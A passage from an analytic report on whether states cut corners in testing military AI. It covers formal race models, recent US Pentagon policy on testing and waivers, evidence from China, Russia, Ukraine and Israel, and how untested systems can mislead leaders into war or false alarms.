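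Short testing adds 8 percentage points of accident risk, which gives the owner an expected loss of 3.2 points. The state compares this with what it expects to gain from haste, *p*G + (1 − *p*)L. The threshold changes a lot with the numbers. If the owner lost 50 points in an accident instead of 40, the threshold would fall to 50 per cent, and if it lost 30, the threshold would rise to 90 per cent. If the missing tests would have found so little that short testing carried only a 6 per cent risk, the state would cut them whatever it believed about its rival. The state leaves harm to the rival out of the comparison, though this is a third of the damage from every accident.

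### What the formal models add

Real states can choose how much to test and may have several rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) allows for both in a model where *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the others, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

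Suppose no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, and all choose the same *s*. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs ε more risk of disaster, which costs it ε/*n*. The two balance at

*s* = μ/(*en*)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two bitter enemies (*e* = 1) and μ = 1, safety is one half and the race has an even chance of ending in disaster. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25. It would have been 0.5 if both had chosen full safety.

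The formulas in the paper give these probabilities of disaster when μ is 2, which means that the range of capability is twice as wide as the most a team can gain by dropping all precautions:

| Race | Nobody's capability is known | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

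Less enmity between teams always reduces the risk, and adding teams usually raises it. Surprisingly, knowledge of the teams' capabilities also tends to raise it. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate, and when everyone's capability is public, the leader takes fewer precautions if the second team is close behind.

These percentages do not carry over to drones. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong and colleagues set everyone's payoff to zero after a disaster, so a disaster harms all competitors equally. An armed drone that shoots a ski patrol harms the two sides very differently. In the model, only the race's single winner can cause a disaster, whereas both neighbours can field drones and have accidents.

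*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft paper about races between states, adds the option of waiting. In each period of the model, a state either deploys the technology or waits and learns more about it. A state that deploys can choose the most powerful version it can build or a weaker one it understands better. A disaster is worse for both states than losing the race.

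In this model, a state that is somewhat behind can be more dangerous than one that has caught up. If enmity is high and its cruder technology has a decent chance of working, it takes risks because it does not expect to win safely. The leader may then take more risks too, to end the race before its rival causes a disaster. States that are level can hope to win without taking such risks, and a state that is hopelessly behind gives up. With moderate enmity, the risk instead rises when the state that is behind catches up.

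Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can make a disaster more likely. In one numerical example with fairly low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt carries a disaster risk below about 17 per cent, but neither does so before mastering the technology if the risk is above about 20 per cent. Research that lowers the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore lead both to deploy that version before they have mastered the technology. Something similar could happen with the border drone if better tests led the ministry to send it on patrols otherwise left to soldiers.

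Stafford and colleagues' main results still hold when a disaster mostly harms the state that caused it, which is closer to an ordinary weapons accident. But they assume a race for a decisive advantage, which a mountain patrol drone would not provide. Where the states could settle on more than one outcome, the reported result is the safest one, so states that coordinate badly would do worse.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of victory. In the two-state game, this corresponds to raising G and L. Most military uses of AI, such as maintenance software or a slightly better patrol drone, probably bring modest leads that a rival can make up, so the second version of the game seems more realistic for them.

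### What it helps to know about a rival

Emery-Xu and colleagues are less pessimistic than Armstrong and colleagues about states learning each other's capabilities. States that discover they are far apart compete less, while those that discover they are close cut safety sharply. On balance, the race is safer when capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, unless the race is highly decisive.

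In both models the information is about how capable a rival is, while the 70 per cent threshold is about how thoroughly it tests. These two kinds of information can have opposite effects, and the ministry's test schedule would reveal both to the neighbour. Learning that the ministry's drone is nearly ready would give the neighbour a reason to hurry, while learning that the ministry will not field it until the winter trials are over would give the neighbour a reason to relax.

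Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study trust more directly. They model two firms that develop a technology until they choose to stop, and suggest that the model may also apply to states. Each firm suspects that the other may be a "crazy type" that never stops. In their main case on trust, a rational firm would prefer to stop if its rival did. When trust is low, both firms race until disaster strikes. When trust is intermediate, they may either stop at once or race to ruin. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. This resembles the 70 per cent threshold, except that at intermediate levels trust alone does not determine the outcome.

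Faster detection of a rival's decision to stop has mixed effects in the model. When detection is slow, stopping first is dangerous because the rival keeps racing until it notices. As detection improves, each firm may prefer to wait for the other to stop and then follow, which can rule out an outcome in which both stop early. Stopping becomes safe only when detection is fast enough. The parallel with military testing is loose, because the model's disasters come from developing a technology, whereas a drone's accidents come from using it. Still, two ministries could each postpone their winter trials until the other's had begun.

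### Reasons to hold back

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) argues that many warnings about military AI assume that states will act against their own interests. Militaries want their systems to work, and a system with serious safety flaws does not work well. Leaders also want to control how a conflict escalates and have little reason to hand that control to software they do not trust. Uncertainty can therefore make states more careful. In the American armed forces, he writes, a key obstacle to adopting AI in critical systems is that it is difficult to validate fully.

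In the two-state game, the ministry's choice depends on how risky it believes short testing to be. If it fears that short testing carries a 20 per cent accident risk instead of 10, it expects to lose 7.2 points from the added risk of not testing fully. That is more than it could lose by fielding second in the milder version of the game, so it would test fully even if it were sure that its rival would not. If it wrongly believes that the risk is only 4 per cent, the expected loss is 0.8 points and it will always cut its tests.

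Horowitz expects states to make both mistakes at different times. Early in the life of a technology, people tend to think it works better than it does. After disappointments and accidents, they trust it too little, even as it improves. With experience, their expectations become accurate. A race to the bottom is most likely in the first stage, when a military is enthusiastic enough about a program to field it while it still has serious faults. Very slow progress would keep the program out of service, and very fast progress might remove the faults before they caused much harm.

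His article is mainly about nuclear forces, where a mistake could do enormous harm and caution is easiest to explain. He expects nuclear powers that are confident they could strike back after an attack to take fewer risks with AI than powers that are not. An air force that buys cheap patrol drones has less to fear from an error. He also says the evidence is too thin to settle the matter, and notes that soldiers who distrust unproven software may clash with governments that want it quickly. If the minister had already promised the drones by January, the officers' caution would not have saved the winter trials.

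Even a large danger may not slow a race. In the first version of the game, where G and L are 10, full testing becomes the best choice only if the owner would lose more than 125 points in an accident. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models the race to AGI, finds that if the first mover gains enough, the players race as if there were no risk, however large the catastrophe. That conclusion is more plausible for a disaster that would ruin everybody, since a player who expects the others to go ahead cannot escape it by waiting. The owner of a faulty drone, however, can reduce its own losses by testing it.

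States may also underestimate how careful their rivals are. In a profile by Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding describes China's remarkable safety record in civil aviation and nuclear power, which he found puzzling. That record is a reason not to start by assuming that the Chinese armed forces test drones badly, although a civilian safety record is weak evidence of how a military tests its weapons.

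### The case for speed

A state can also lose lives by testing for too long. Horowitz gives the example of the American Civil War. Breech-loading and repeating rifles were mature when it began, but leading Union generals distrusted them and preferred the muzzle-loaders their soldiers knew. Research suggests that the delay probably hurt the Union Army. Since the new rifles already worked, the example better supports acting on good evidence than cutting tests short.

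A state has a stronger case for fielding a system early when people are dying without it. Suppose drone attacks on a city kill ten people a month, and a new air defence system would prevent half of those deaths. Delaying it for six more months of testing would lead to 30 deaths that it could have prevented. If those tests would cut the chance of an accident that kills 40 people from 10 per cent to 2, they would save 3.2 lives on average, so the army should field the system now. On a quiet border, where nobody would die during the delay, the same calculation favours waiting.

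Use in the field is also a form of testing. An army that flies 100 drone sorties a day gets 3,000 trials a month, in real weather, with tired crews and against an enemy trying to fool the software. The army learns from them only if its units keep records, and the results apply mainly to that war. A drone that does well against an invading army may still misidentify a ski patrol in peacetime.

Stafford and colleagues quote a warning by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn that the riskiest period comes immediately after AI makes a new capability possible, when errors and misunderstandings are relatively likely. A ministry in a hurry could still reduce the danger to its neighbour if, for the first winter, it flew the drones unarmed or well inside its own territory, and compared what the software would have shot at with what was there.

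## What is known about how states test now

Whether a real ministry would fly its drones unarmed for a first winter depends on what its rules require, who can waive them and how its test units behave. Foreigners can often read the rules and sometimes learn who can waive them, but they rarely see what happens on the test range.

To prove that a state bypassed testing, an outsider needs evidence about both a system's tests and its entry into service. A rule that lets an official waive a test is weaker evidence, because the official may never use it. Secrecy is weaker still, because a state can test a weapon thoroughly and publish nothing. Most of the known powers to waive tests are American because the United States publishes much more about its testing than China or Russia does. They are not evidence that most untested weapons are American.

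### The American directive on autonomous weapons

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is the main American policy on weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. The Biden administration issued the 2023 version. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (quoted by the Associated Press in *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

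Under the directive, testers have to show that such a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. If the software changes after the first operational test, they must check that the weapon's safety features still work. Three senior officials have to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before troops receive them. The second approval depends on adequate testing. If there is an urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this senior review, but not the legal review.

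If the border drone were American, it would need both approvals, because it can fire without waiting for an operator. Summer trials would probably not count as realistic testing for a mountain border in January. The drone's backers could ask for a waiver on grounds of urgent need, but saving four months on a quiet border would be a weak case for one. The law on operational testing might not protect the neighbour's ski patrol, because its strictest rules apply to major programmes and a cheap drone may be too small to qualify.

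In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. He also required "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" of AI across the national security agencies, gave them 120 days to submit standard methods for this work, and called for an AI test range if Congress provides the money. He also told the agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and make the most advanced models widely available "without delay".

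Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift from governance first to speed first. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. That criticism is about how the government may use AI on its own citizens, so it has little bearing on military testing.

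The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September. The new directive was still not public in late September, according to *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란* in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, which relied on a Washington Post report. The Pentagon may have finished the directive without publishing it. Until it is published, outsiders cannot tell whether the requirement for realistic tests, the senior review or the waiver has changed.

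### The January strategy and its waiver board

Five months before the presidential memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out an AI strategy that presents testing mainly as a source of delay. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration now calls the Department of Defense, wants to eliminate "blockers" to "test and evaluation and certification", contracting, hiring "and other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". Hegseth may want to remove whatever slows testing down, such as a queue for the test range, or he may regard the tests themselves as blockers. The phrase "other policies" favours the second reading, because it lists testing among the things that inhibit experimentation and fielding.

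The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive "non-statutory requirements". The board cannot waive the operational tests that Congress requires of major weapon programmes, but most AI software is not a major programme. If an office wants to give headquarters staff a new planning model, many of the tests it must complete first probably come from policies the board could waive. Directive 3000.09 is also a department policy rather than a law, but it has its own waiver procedure, and Hegseth did not say in the memo whether the board may overrule it. The memo shows that officials have permission to bypass some tests, but not that they have done so.

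Hegseth also wants the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a "primary procurement criterion" for future purchases. A supplier that asks for two more months of testing could therefore lose the contract to one that does not. If such a model ever became part of an autonomous weapon, the target would be hard to reconcile with the directive's rule on software changes, because each new version would need fresh safety checks within the month.

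He said that commercial models are becoming "smarter and more robust every day", so the armed forces should not rely on ones that are months or years old. He called military AI a race and argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". If a new model makes fewer mistakes than the old one, a long test programme does keep troops using the worse one. But someone has to compare the two to find out which is worse, and a model that is better on average may still have a new fault.

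Hegseth planned to continue testing through more simulation, competitions in which combat units try out new ways of fighting with AI, and experiments that put software in operators' hands and collect their comments within days. Much of this testing would take place after the software is in use. That may be sensible for a program that drafts maintenance schedules, since a clerk can correct a bad schedule, but an armed drone could shoot someone by mistake before operators report a fault.

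Other rules have become stricter. Instructions from the Pentagon's chief information officer on AI-written software took effect on 8 September 2026. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that programmers must treat such code as unverified and give it much the same review and security testing as human-written code. A human must approve any AI-generated change that affects safety. If an AI program rewrote part of the drone's targeting software, a person would therefore have to check the change, but that check would not reveal a fault caused by missing winter pictures.

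### Fewer people to check the tests

The best-documented change in American practice is the cut to DOT&E, the office that oversees operational testing. The directive on autonomous weapons relies on DOT&E to judge whether the systems the office oversees have been tested realistically. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), a memo of 27 May, Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. He also ended its contractor support within a week, though the office could ask for some of it back after 60 days.

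His stated reason was that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. The office would waste time and money if it repeated the work of the armed services' own testers, but in August 2026 members of the Senate and House armed services committees were still asking him for the analysis behind his claims, in a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026).

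The size of the staff cut depends on the baseline. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) counted 94 people before the memo, so a new total of 45 would be a cut of 52 per cent. The legislators' letter, citing a new GAO audit, reports a fall from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, or 76 per cent. The first comparison includes military staff, while the second covers only civilian posts, some of which may have been vacant before the cut.

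The same letter reports that the office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes to 173. The number of programmes per authorised civilian post rose from about two to almost six. These averages are only a rough guide to workload, because they leave out military staff and contractors and include administrative staff who oversee no programmes.

In its June 2026 audit, GAO found that the reorganisation had simplified some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. A stopped contract disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months. Some of the officers who follow individual programmes told the auditors that they now had more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know. They thought this increased the risk that troops would receive weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls". The letter presents that warning as GAO's own finding, but the auditors'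 summary attributes it to the officers. These officers know the work well, but they also have an interest in the matter, since their office had just lost most of its civilian posts.

The officers also worried about the "middle tier of acquisition", a faster route for building prototypes and fielding them. They told GAO that the armed services could use it to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. According to the letter, only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on this route were on the office's oversight list in February 2026, so independent experts were not watching most of them. The rest may still have been tested well, because the services run operational tests themselves and the office mainly reviews their plans and results.

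By 31 July 2026 the office's unclassified annual reports had also disappeared from its website, according to the letter. The legislators want them restored. Removing the reports is secrecy rather than bypassed testing, but it makes it harder for the public to discover if tests are bypassed in future. It also removes one of the few sources from which a foreign government could learn that an American weapon had been properly tested.

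### Counter-drone weapons and Project Agincourt

In autumn 2026 Hegseth issued a directive to speed up the US military's work on weapons that shoot down or jam small drones. American bases had recently seen a surge of unauthorised drone flights, some reportedly in coordinated swarms. A spokesperson for the counter-drone task force said that it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*).

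ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes the rules Hegseth signed on 28 September for countering unmanned aircraft systems (UAS). The armed services may not repeat a system's safety review for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. Legal reviews should take no more than ten days. When testing points to low or manageable risk, officials are to give interim approval so that troops can use a weapon before the paperwork is finished.

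Suppose a base commander near a city asks for a new jammer, and a safety officer wants two more weeks to check whether it disturbs the radios of passing airliners. If the officer refuses, he must sign an explanation that goes to the task force. If he does not answer within 30 days, the commander must notify Hegseth's office. In a corrected version of the memo, dated 5 November, Hegseth told officials to record any delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction", according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. The published accounts mention no similar report for an official who approves a weapon too early, so an official who is unsure has a reason to approve it.

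The memo still leaves considerable protection in place. Interim approval depends on test results, so an untested system would not qualify. In a press release that the St Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the department insists that the memo does not authorise violations of law or "compromises to public or Service member safety". Hegseth mostly shortened the time between a test and the resulting decision. Sharing results between services is also sensible, as long as their conditions are similar. The weak point is the judgement that nothing material has changed, because a jammer that passed its tests in an empty desert might have very different effects beside an airport.

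Many counter-drone weapons may not need the senior review under Directive 3000.09, which exempts operator-supervised systems that defend occupied bases against sudden or massed attacks. The exemption makes sense because such attacks can be too fast for a human to approve each shot. But it also means that a base on a tense border could field an automatic gun with less high-level scrutiny than the patrol drone in the border case would need.

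Two days after the counter-drone memo, Hegseth launched Project Agincourt, a one-year effort to put the American military's scattered drone programmes under a new Autonomous Warfare Command. The project's lead office is to develop a way of buying drones that "emphasizes rapid testing and fielding", according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. That office would also handle development testing, while a separate task force would handle operational testing, training and deployment.

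An organisation that both tests and deploys a drone will understand how troops use it. But it would also have to report any faults in a weapon it is supposed to get into service, and Congress made DOT&E independent in 1983 to avoid that conflict of interest. DOT&E can still oversee the larger programmes if it has enough staff. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a similar command with its own operational test authority, so Congress may write into law that one organisation can do both jobs.

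The leaders of the Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command project want the command to begin work by 1 October 2027. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that they set deadlines in a memo of 30 November 2026 for nominating a commander, planning careers in robotics and discussing legal powers with Congress. How the command will test its drones may become clear only when it begins to buy them.

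### China

Chinese rules from 2022 also require the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to test its equipment, but foreign readers cannot learn from state media's description of the 56 articles who may waive a test or how often tests are waived.

Chinese defence experts have written frankly that poor data, weak sensors and communications, and the difficulty of testing AI and knowing when to trust it could all hold back its military use. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports these concerns from a review of dozens of Chinese-language journal articles. Many of the articles predate the current generation of AI models, so they are better evidence of how Chinese experts thought about the problem than of what the PLA can do now.

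These articles are evidence that Chinese experts take testing seriously, since people rarely write papers about problems they do not care about. An American official could also cite them as evidence that Chinese testing is weak, but they are no stronger evidence for that. American experts have made similar complaints about the Pentagon's data and standard tests, and an academic who describes a shortage of good test data may also be seeking research funding. The articles do not show whether any Chinese unit received a system before its tests were complete.

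Reuters reported in October 2025 that Norinco, a state-owned Chinese arms maker, had unveiled a military vehicle in February that used AI from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. DeepSeek had released its best-known model only a month earlier, though the vehicle may have used an older one. If Norinco had put the new model into a working vehicle within weeks, it would have matched the Pentagon's 30-day target almost a year before Hegseth announced it. But a company can unveil a vehicle long before any army accepts it, and an army would normally test it in between. Whether the PLA bypassed testing depends on when it received the vehicle and what trials came first.

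### Russia, Ukraine and Israel

Armies at war often test their weapons in combat. Sergei Shoigu, then Russia's defence minister, said in 2021 that Russian forces had tested more than 320 kinds of weapons in Syria. One of them was the Uran-9, an armed robot vehicle that soldiers steer by remote control. Andrei Anisimov, a researcher at a Defence Ministry institute, told a conference in 2018 that operators had lost control of the vehicle 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. He said it also had trouble with its sensors and could not fire accurately while moving.

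Russia announced in January 2019 that the Uran-9 had entered service. This comes closer to bypassed testing than anything in the Chinese evidence, because the trial, the poor results and the decision to accept the vehicle are all on record. It is not known whether engineers had repaired the vehicle by then. If they had not, the army ignored its own results. If the repairs had been made, the trial in Syria served its purpose, although it exposed people near the vehicle to a risk they would not have faced on a closed range. The Uran-9 was also not a machine-learning system, so the case is better evidence of how Russia handles test results than of how it tests AI.

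Ukraine now has a public programme for testing weapons at the front, where trials are more realistic than most peacetime tests could be. In July 2025 the government's defence technology agency, Brave1, invited foreign companies to send weapons for Ukrainian troops to try in combat and report on.

Such trials reveal more about whether a drone can hit a chosen target than about whether software can choose the right one. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that software that guides a drone's final approach could raise the share of successful strikes from 10 or 20 per cent to 70 or 80 per cent. A crew quickly sees whether its drone hit the vehicle the crew selected, but may never learn whether software selecting targets by itself would have mistaken a tractor for a gun carrier.

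The most detailed account of a wartime accuracy check comes from Israel, and the Israeli army disputes much of it. In April 2024 +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a program that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to militant groups. They said that about two weeks into the war, officers checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that the program was right about 90 per cent of the time. The army then approved its general use. The officers said they sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike.

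If the sample of 300 names was fair and the checkers were right to count 30 mistakes, the true error rate was probably between 7 and 13 per cent. According to the magazine, the program marked as many as 37,000 people, so an error rate of 10 per cent would mean about 3,700 wrong names. If the account is accurate, the army ran this test, knew roughly how often the program was wrong, and used it anyway. The army denied using AI to identify militants, and described the system as a database that helped analysts, who had to examine each target independently.

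### Do competitors show "little regard" for oversight?

In NSPM-11, Trump claimed that competitors had continued to deploy AI and autonomous technologies for military and intelligence purposes "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". He named no country, system or incident. Poor oversight also does not necessarily mean poor testing, since an army can test a drone for a year and then let it fire without supervision.

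The claim is best supported on civil liberties. China's use of AI to watch its own population is well documented, but this involves the police and security services far more than weapons tests. The public evidence is much thinner for military systems, and for the charge that any of these states has bypassed testing.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What would prove bypassed testing |
| --- | --- | --- |
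| The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board | Permission to waive some test rules | A waived test, and proof that the system then entered service |
| Cuts to the American test office | Fewer independent checks | A weapon in service without a test it needed |
| China's 56 articles | A duty to test | PLA test records or an accident inquiry |
| Russia's Uran-9 | Poor results before the vehicle entered service | Proof that its faults remained |
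| Israel's Lavender | Disputed accounts of a known error rate | Army records of the check and the approval |

The White House may have secret intelligence about Chinese or Russian systems, but readers without access to that intelligence cannot confirm or rule out the general claim. In the same memorandum, Trump told the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI, including how other governments regulate it.

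A Chinese reader of American policy would have plenty of material for the same accusation. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting guidance without announcing the change. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the new guidance describes future systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it. It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' advances may require "completely autonomous systems". The reader could also cite the cuts to the test office, the missing annual reports and the board that can waive test rules.

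A Chinese officer could also point to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which wanted a contractual assurance that the military would not use its AI in fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth insisted that the military be allowed to use it for any purpose the Pentagon considered lawful. Fudan University, in Shanghai, has published an account of NSPM-11 that cites an American analysis describing one clause as an attempt to limit companies' freedom to interrupt or change their services during national security missions. The Chinese officer might see this as the removal of one of the last outside checks. An American officer would answer that no army can let a supplier switch off its software during a battle.

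At the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in September 2026, American and Russian diplomats reportedly led late changes that removed requirements that such weapons work predictably and reliably and that a human review targets before an attack. Segye Ilbo reported this based on a Washington Post story that relied on anonymous sources, and neither government answered the Post's questions. If the report is true, the United States worked with one of its main competitors to weaken the kind of oversight that it accuses competitors of neglecting.

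The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The revised guidance says that relying on AI alone would raise serious moral and legal problems. The operational testing law is still in force, and NSPM-11 also requires testing. Without test records, these American rules and assurances deserve the same level of trust as the PLA's assurances and China's 56 articles.

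Officials on either side are unlikely to be so even-handed, because they know their own testers but see only the other side's waivers and secrecy. Each government's confidence in the other could therefore fall below the 70 per cent that full testing requires in the milder version of the two-state game.

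## How untested systems mislead the leaders who own them

Officials who trust their testers can still be wrong about their own weapons. In the border case, the missing winter trials could lead the minister to miscalculate without any accident, even if the drone never fired. He might reject a border compromise because he thought his drones would win a fight. He might also send troops forward because his software had mistaken ski patrols across the valley for rocket teams.

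### Too sure of winning

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the American political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when war destroys things that both sides could have kept. Because of these losses, there should be some way to divide whatever they dispute that both prefer to fighting. One of his answers was that each state knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and has a reason to exaggerate that strength.

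Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 1 to each. A believes it would win a war with probability 0.75, B puts A's chance at 0.5, and war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. A expects 0.65 from fighting, so it will accept no less in a settlement. B expects 0.40 from fighting, so it will concede no more than 0.60. No deal satisfies both, although each side reasons correctly from its own estimate.

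More generally, if A puts its chance of winning at *a*, B puts A's chance at *b*, and war costs each side *c*, then A demands at least *a* − *c* and B concedes at most *b* + *c*. A deal exists only when

*a* − *b* ≤ 2*c*

In the example the two sides disagree by 0.25, which is more than the 0.20 that a war would cost them together.

Now suppose A's confidence comes from its new drones. It thinks it would win with probability 0.85 if they work in winter and 0.35 if they don't, and it is 80 per cent sure that they work, so it puts its overall chance of winning at 0.75. If honest winter trials cut its confidence in the drones to 40 per cent, that estimate falls to 0.55. A would then accept a share of 0.45, and both sides would prefer any split that gives A between 0.45 and 0.60 to war. If A skips the trials, turns down 0.60 and fights, it can expect only 0.45. Compared with the 0.60 split, A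 loses 0.15 and B loses 0.05.

A low offer from B might mean that B has seen a weakness in the drones. But B gains by looking unimpressed whatever it believes, so A has good reason to ignore the hint.

Such errors are more dangerous when both sides expect to lose little in a war except machines. If each expected losses of only 0.02, a disagreement of more than 0.04 would be enough to prevent a deal. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* (2025) makes the related argument that autonomous systems may lower the political and moral threshold for fighting because fewer soldiers die.

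One model of patrol drone would rarely change a country's chance of winning by 20 percentage points. An error that large would probably need a fault in many weapons at once, or in software the whole army relies on. A smaller error could matter if the two sides were already close to the limit. Skipping a test would make the minister overconfident only if he relied on the maker's demonstration or on hope instead. A careful planner without winter results would say that nobody knows how the drones perform in snow.

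There is some evidence that people under pressure are too hopeful about weapons whose effects are uncertain. In *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea*, Jacquelyn Schneider describes a wargame she ran on cyber weapons. The players were on the brink of nuclear war and saw no clear way to calm the crisis or win it. They then received a new cyber weapon to attack the enemy's nuclear command and communications. They were warned that the size and duration of its effects were uncertain, but many dismissed the uncertainty. Players who overestimated such weapons were more likely to strike first at nuclear arsenals, and those with little nuclear expertise were the most prone to do so.

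The game was about cyber weapons rather than AI, and its players risked nothing. But it suggests that a test report listing a result as "unknown" may not restrain a leader who badly needs the weapon to work. Schneider also expects authoritarian leaders who distrust their officers to prefer AI that supports what they already want. Elected governments also have ways of keeping bad news from their leaders, as the dispute over the Bradley's tests showed.

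Testing corrects a state's view of its own weapons, but it corrects a rival's view only if the rival learns the results and believes them. In the example with A and B, if A tested its drones thoroughly and in secret, its estimate of 0.75 may be right and B's 0.5 wrong. B then offers too little, and more tests by A won't help. Good results could even widen the gap, because A would become more confident while B saw nothing. If A could persuade B that the true chance was 0.7, B would concede up to 0.80, and any split between 0.65 and 0.80 would avoid a war. But B expects A to boast, and results detailed enough to convince B might also show it how to defeat the drones.

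### When the warning is wrong

Leaders rarely look at raw pictures from a drone. They see a map or a summary that a decision-support system put together from many reports. If the border drone's software labels ten ski patrols as rocket teams, the minister sees ten rocket symbols near his frontier. All ten come from the same fault, though they look like separate pieces of evidence. If he moves his artillery forward in response, the neighbour will see real preparations for war.

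A CSET policy brief describes how inadvertent escalation can result when a leader relies on bad information from a system that is insecure, poorly trained or used for the wrong kind of problem. Leaders want AI to reduce their uncertainty about the enemy, but they then have to worry about whether the AI itself has failed. Finding a fault during a crisis can be dangerous too. A government that discovers an intruder in its command software may doubt that its forces could survive an attack, and may decide to strike while it still can.

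The best-known false warning happened in the Soviet Union, long before military headquarters used machine learning. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, satellites signaled that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the officer on duty in a bunker south of Moscow. Tensions were high that month because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, killing 269 people.

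Petrov reported a false alarm before he could be sure it was one. David Hoffman recounts in *The Dead Hand* (2009) that Petrov doubted the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Ground radars had not confirmed the launches, and he did not fully trust the satellite system, which had entered service only the year before. Investigators later found that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile flames.

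How close this came to war is disputed. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that a nuclear launch would have needed confirmation from several systems, so a mistake by Petrov might not have led to one. The episode shows how hard such a system is to test, because the fault appeared only when the sun, the clouds and a satellite lined up in an unusual way. It does not prove that the Soviet military skipped a test.

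A machine-learning system for the same job would be even harder to test. No country has ever launched a large nuclear missile attack, so engineers have no real example to train or test it on. They would have to use missile tests, space launches and simulations, and the software would learn what its designers thought an attack would look like. They could count false alarms in peacetime, but this would be slow, for the same statistical reason that a few clean trials are weak evidence. A system would need about 30 years without a false alarm to show with 95 per cent confidence that it raises fewer than one a decade, and its owners would surely change the software before then.

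Independent evidence helps much more than a longer wait. Suppose a real attack has one chance in 1,000 of happening in a given year, and a warning system always detects a real attack but also raises one false alarm a year. An alarm then has about one chance in 1,000 of being real. If a separate radar wrongly confirms one false alarm in 1,000, an alarm reported by both is about as likely to be real as false. Petrov could check a separate radar, which showed no attack.

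A second AI tool is not necessarily an independent check on the first. If both were trained on the same pictures or run on the same language model, they may make the same mistake at the same time. A general who uses one to confirm the other may then become more confident without having learned anything new.

### How people use a machine's advice

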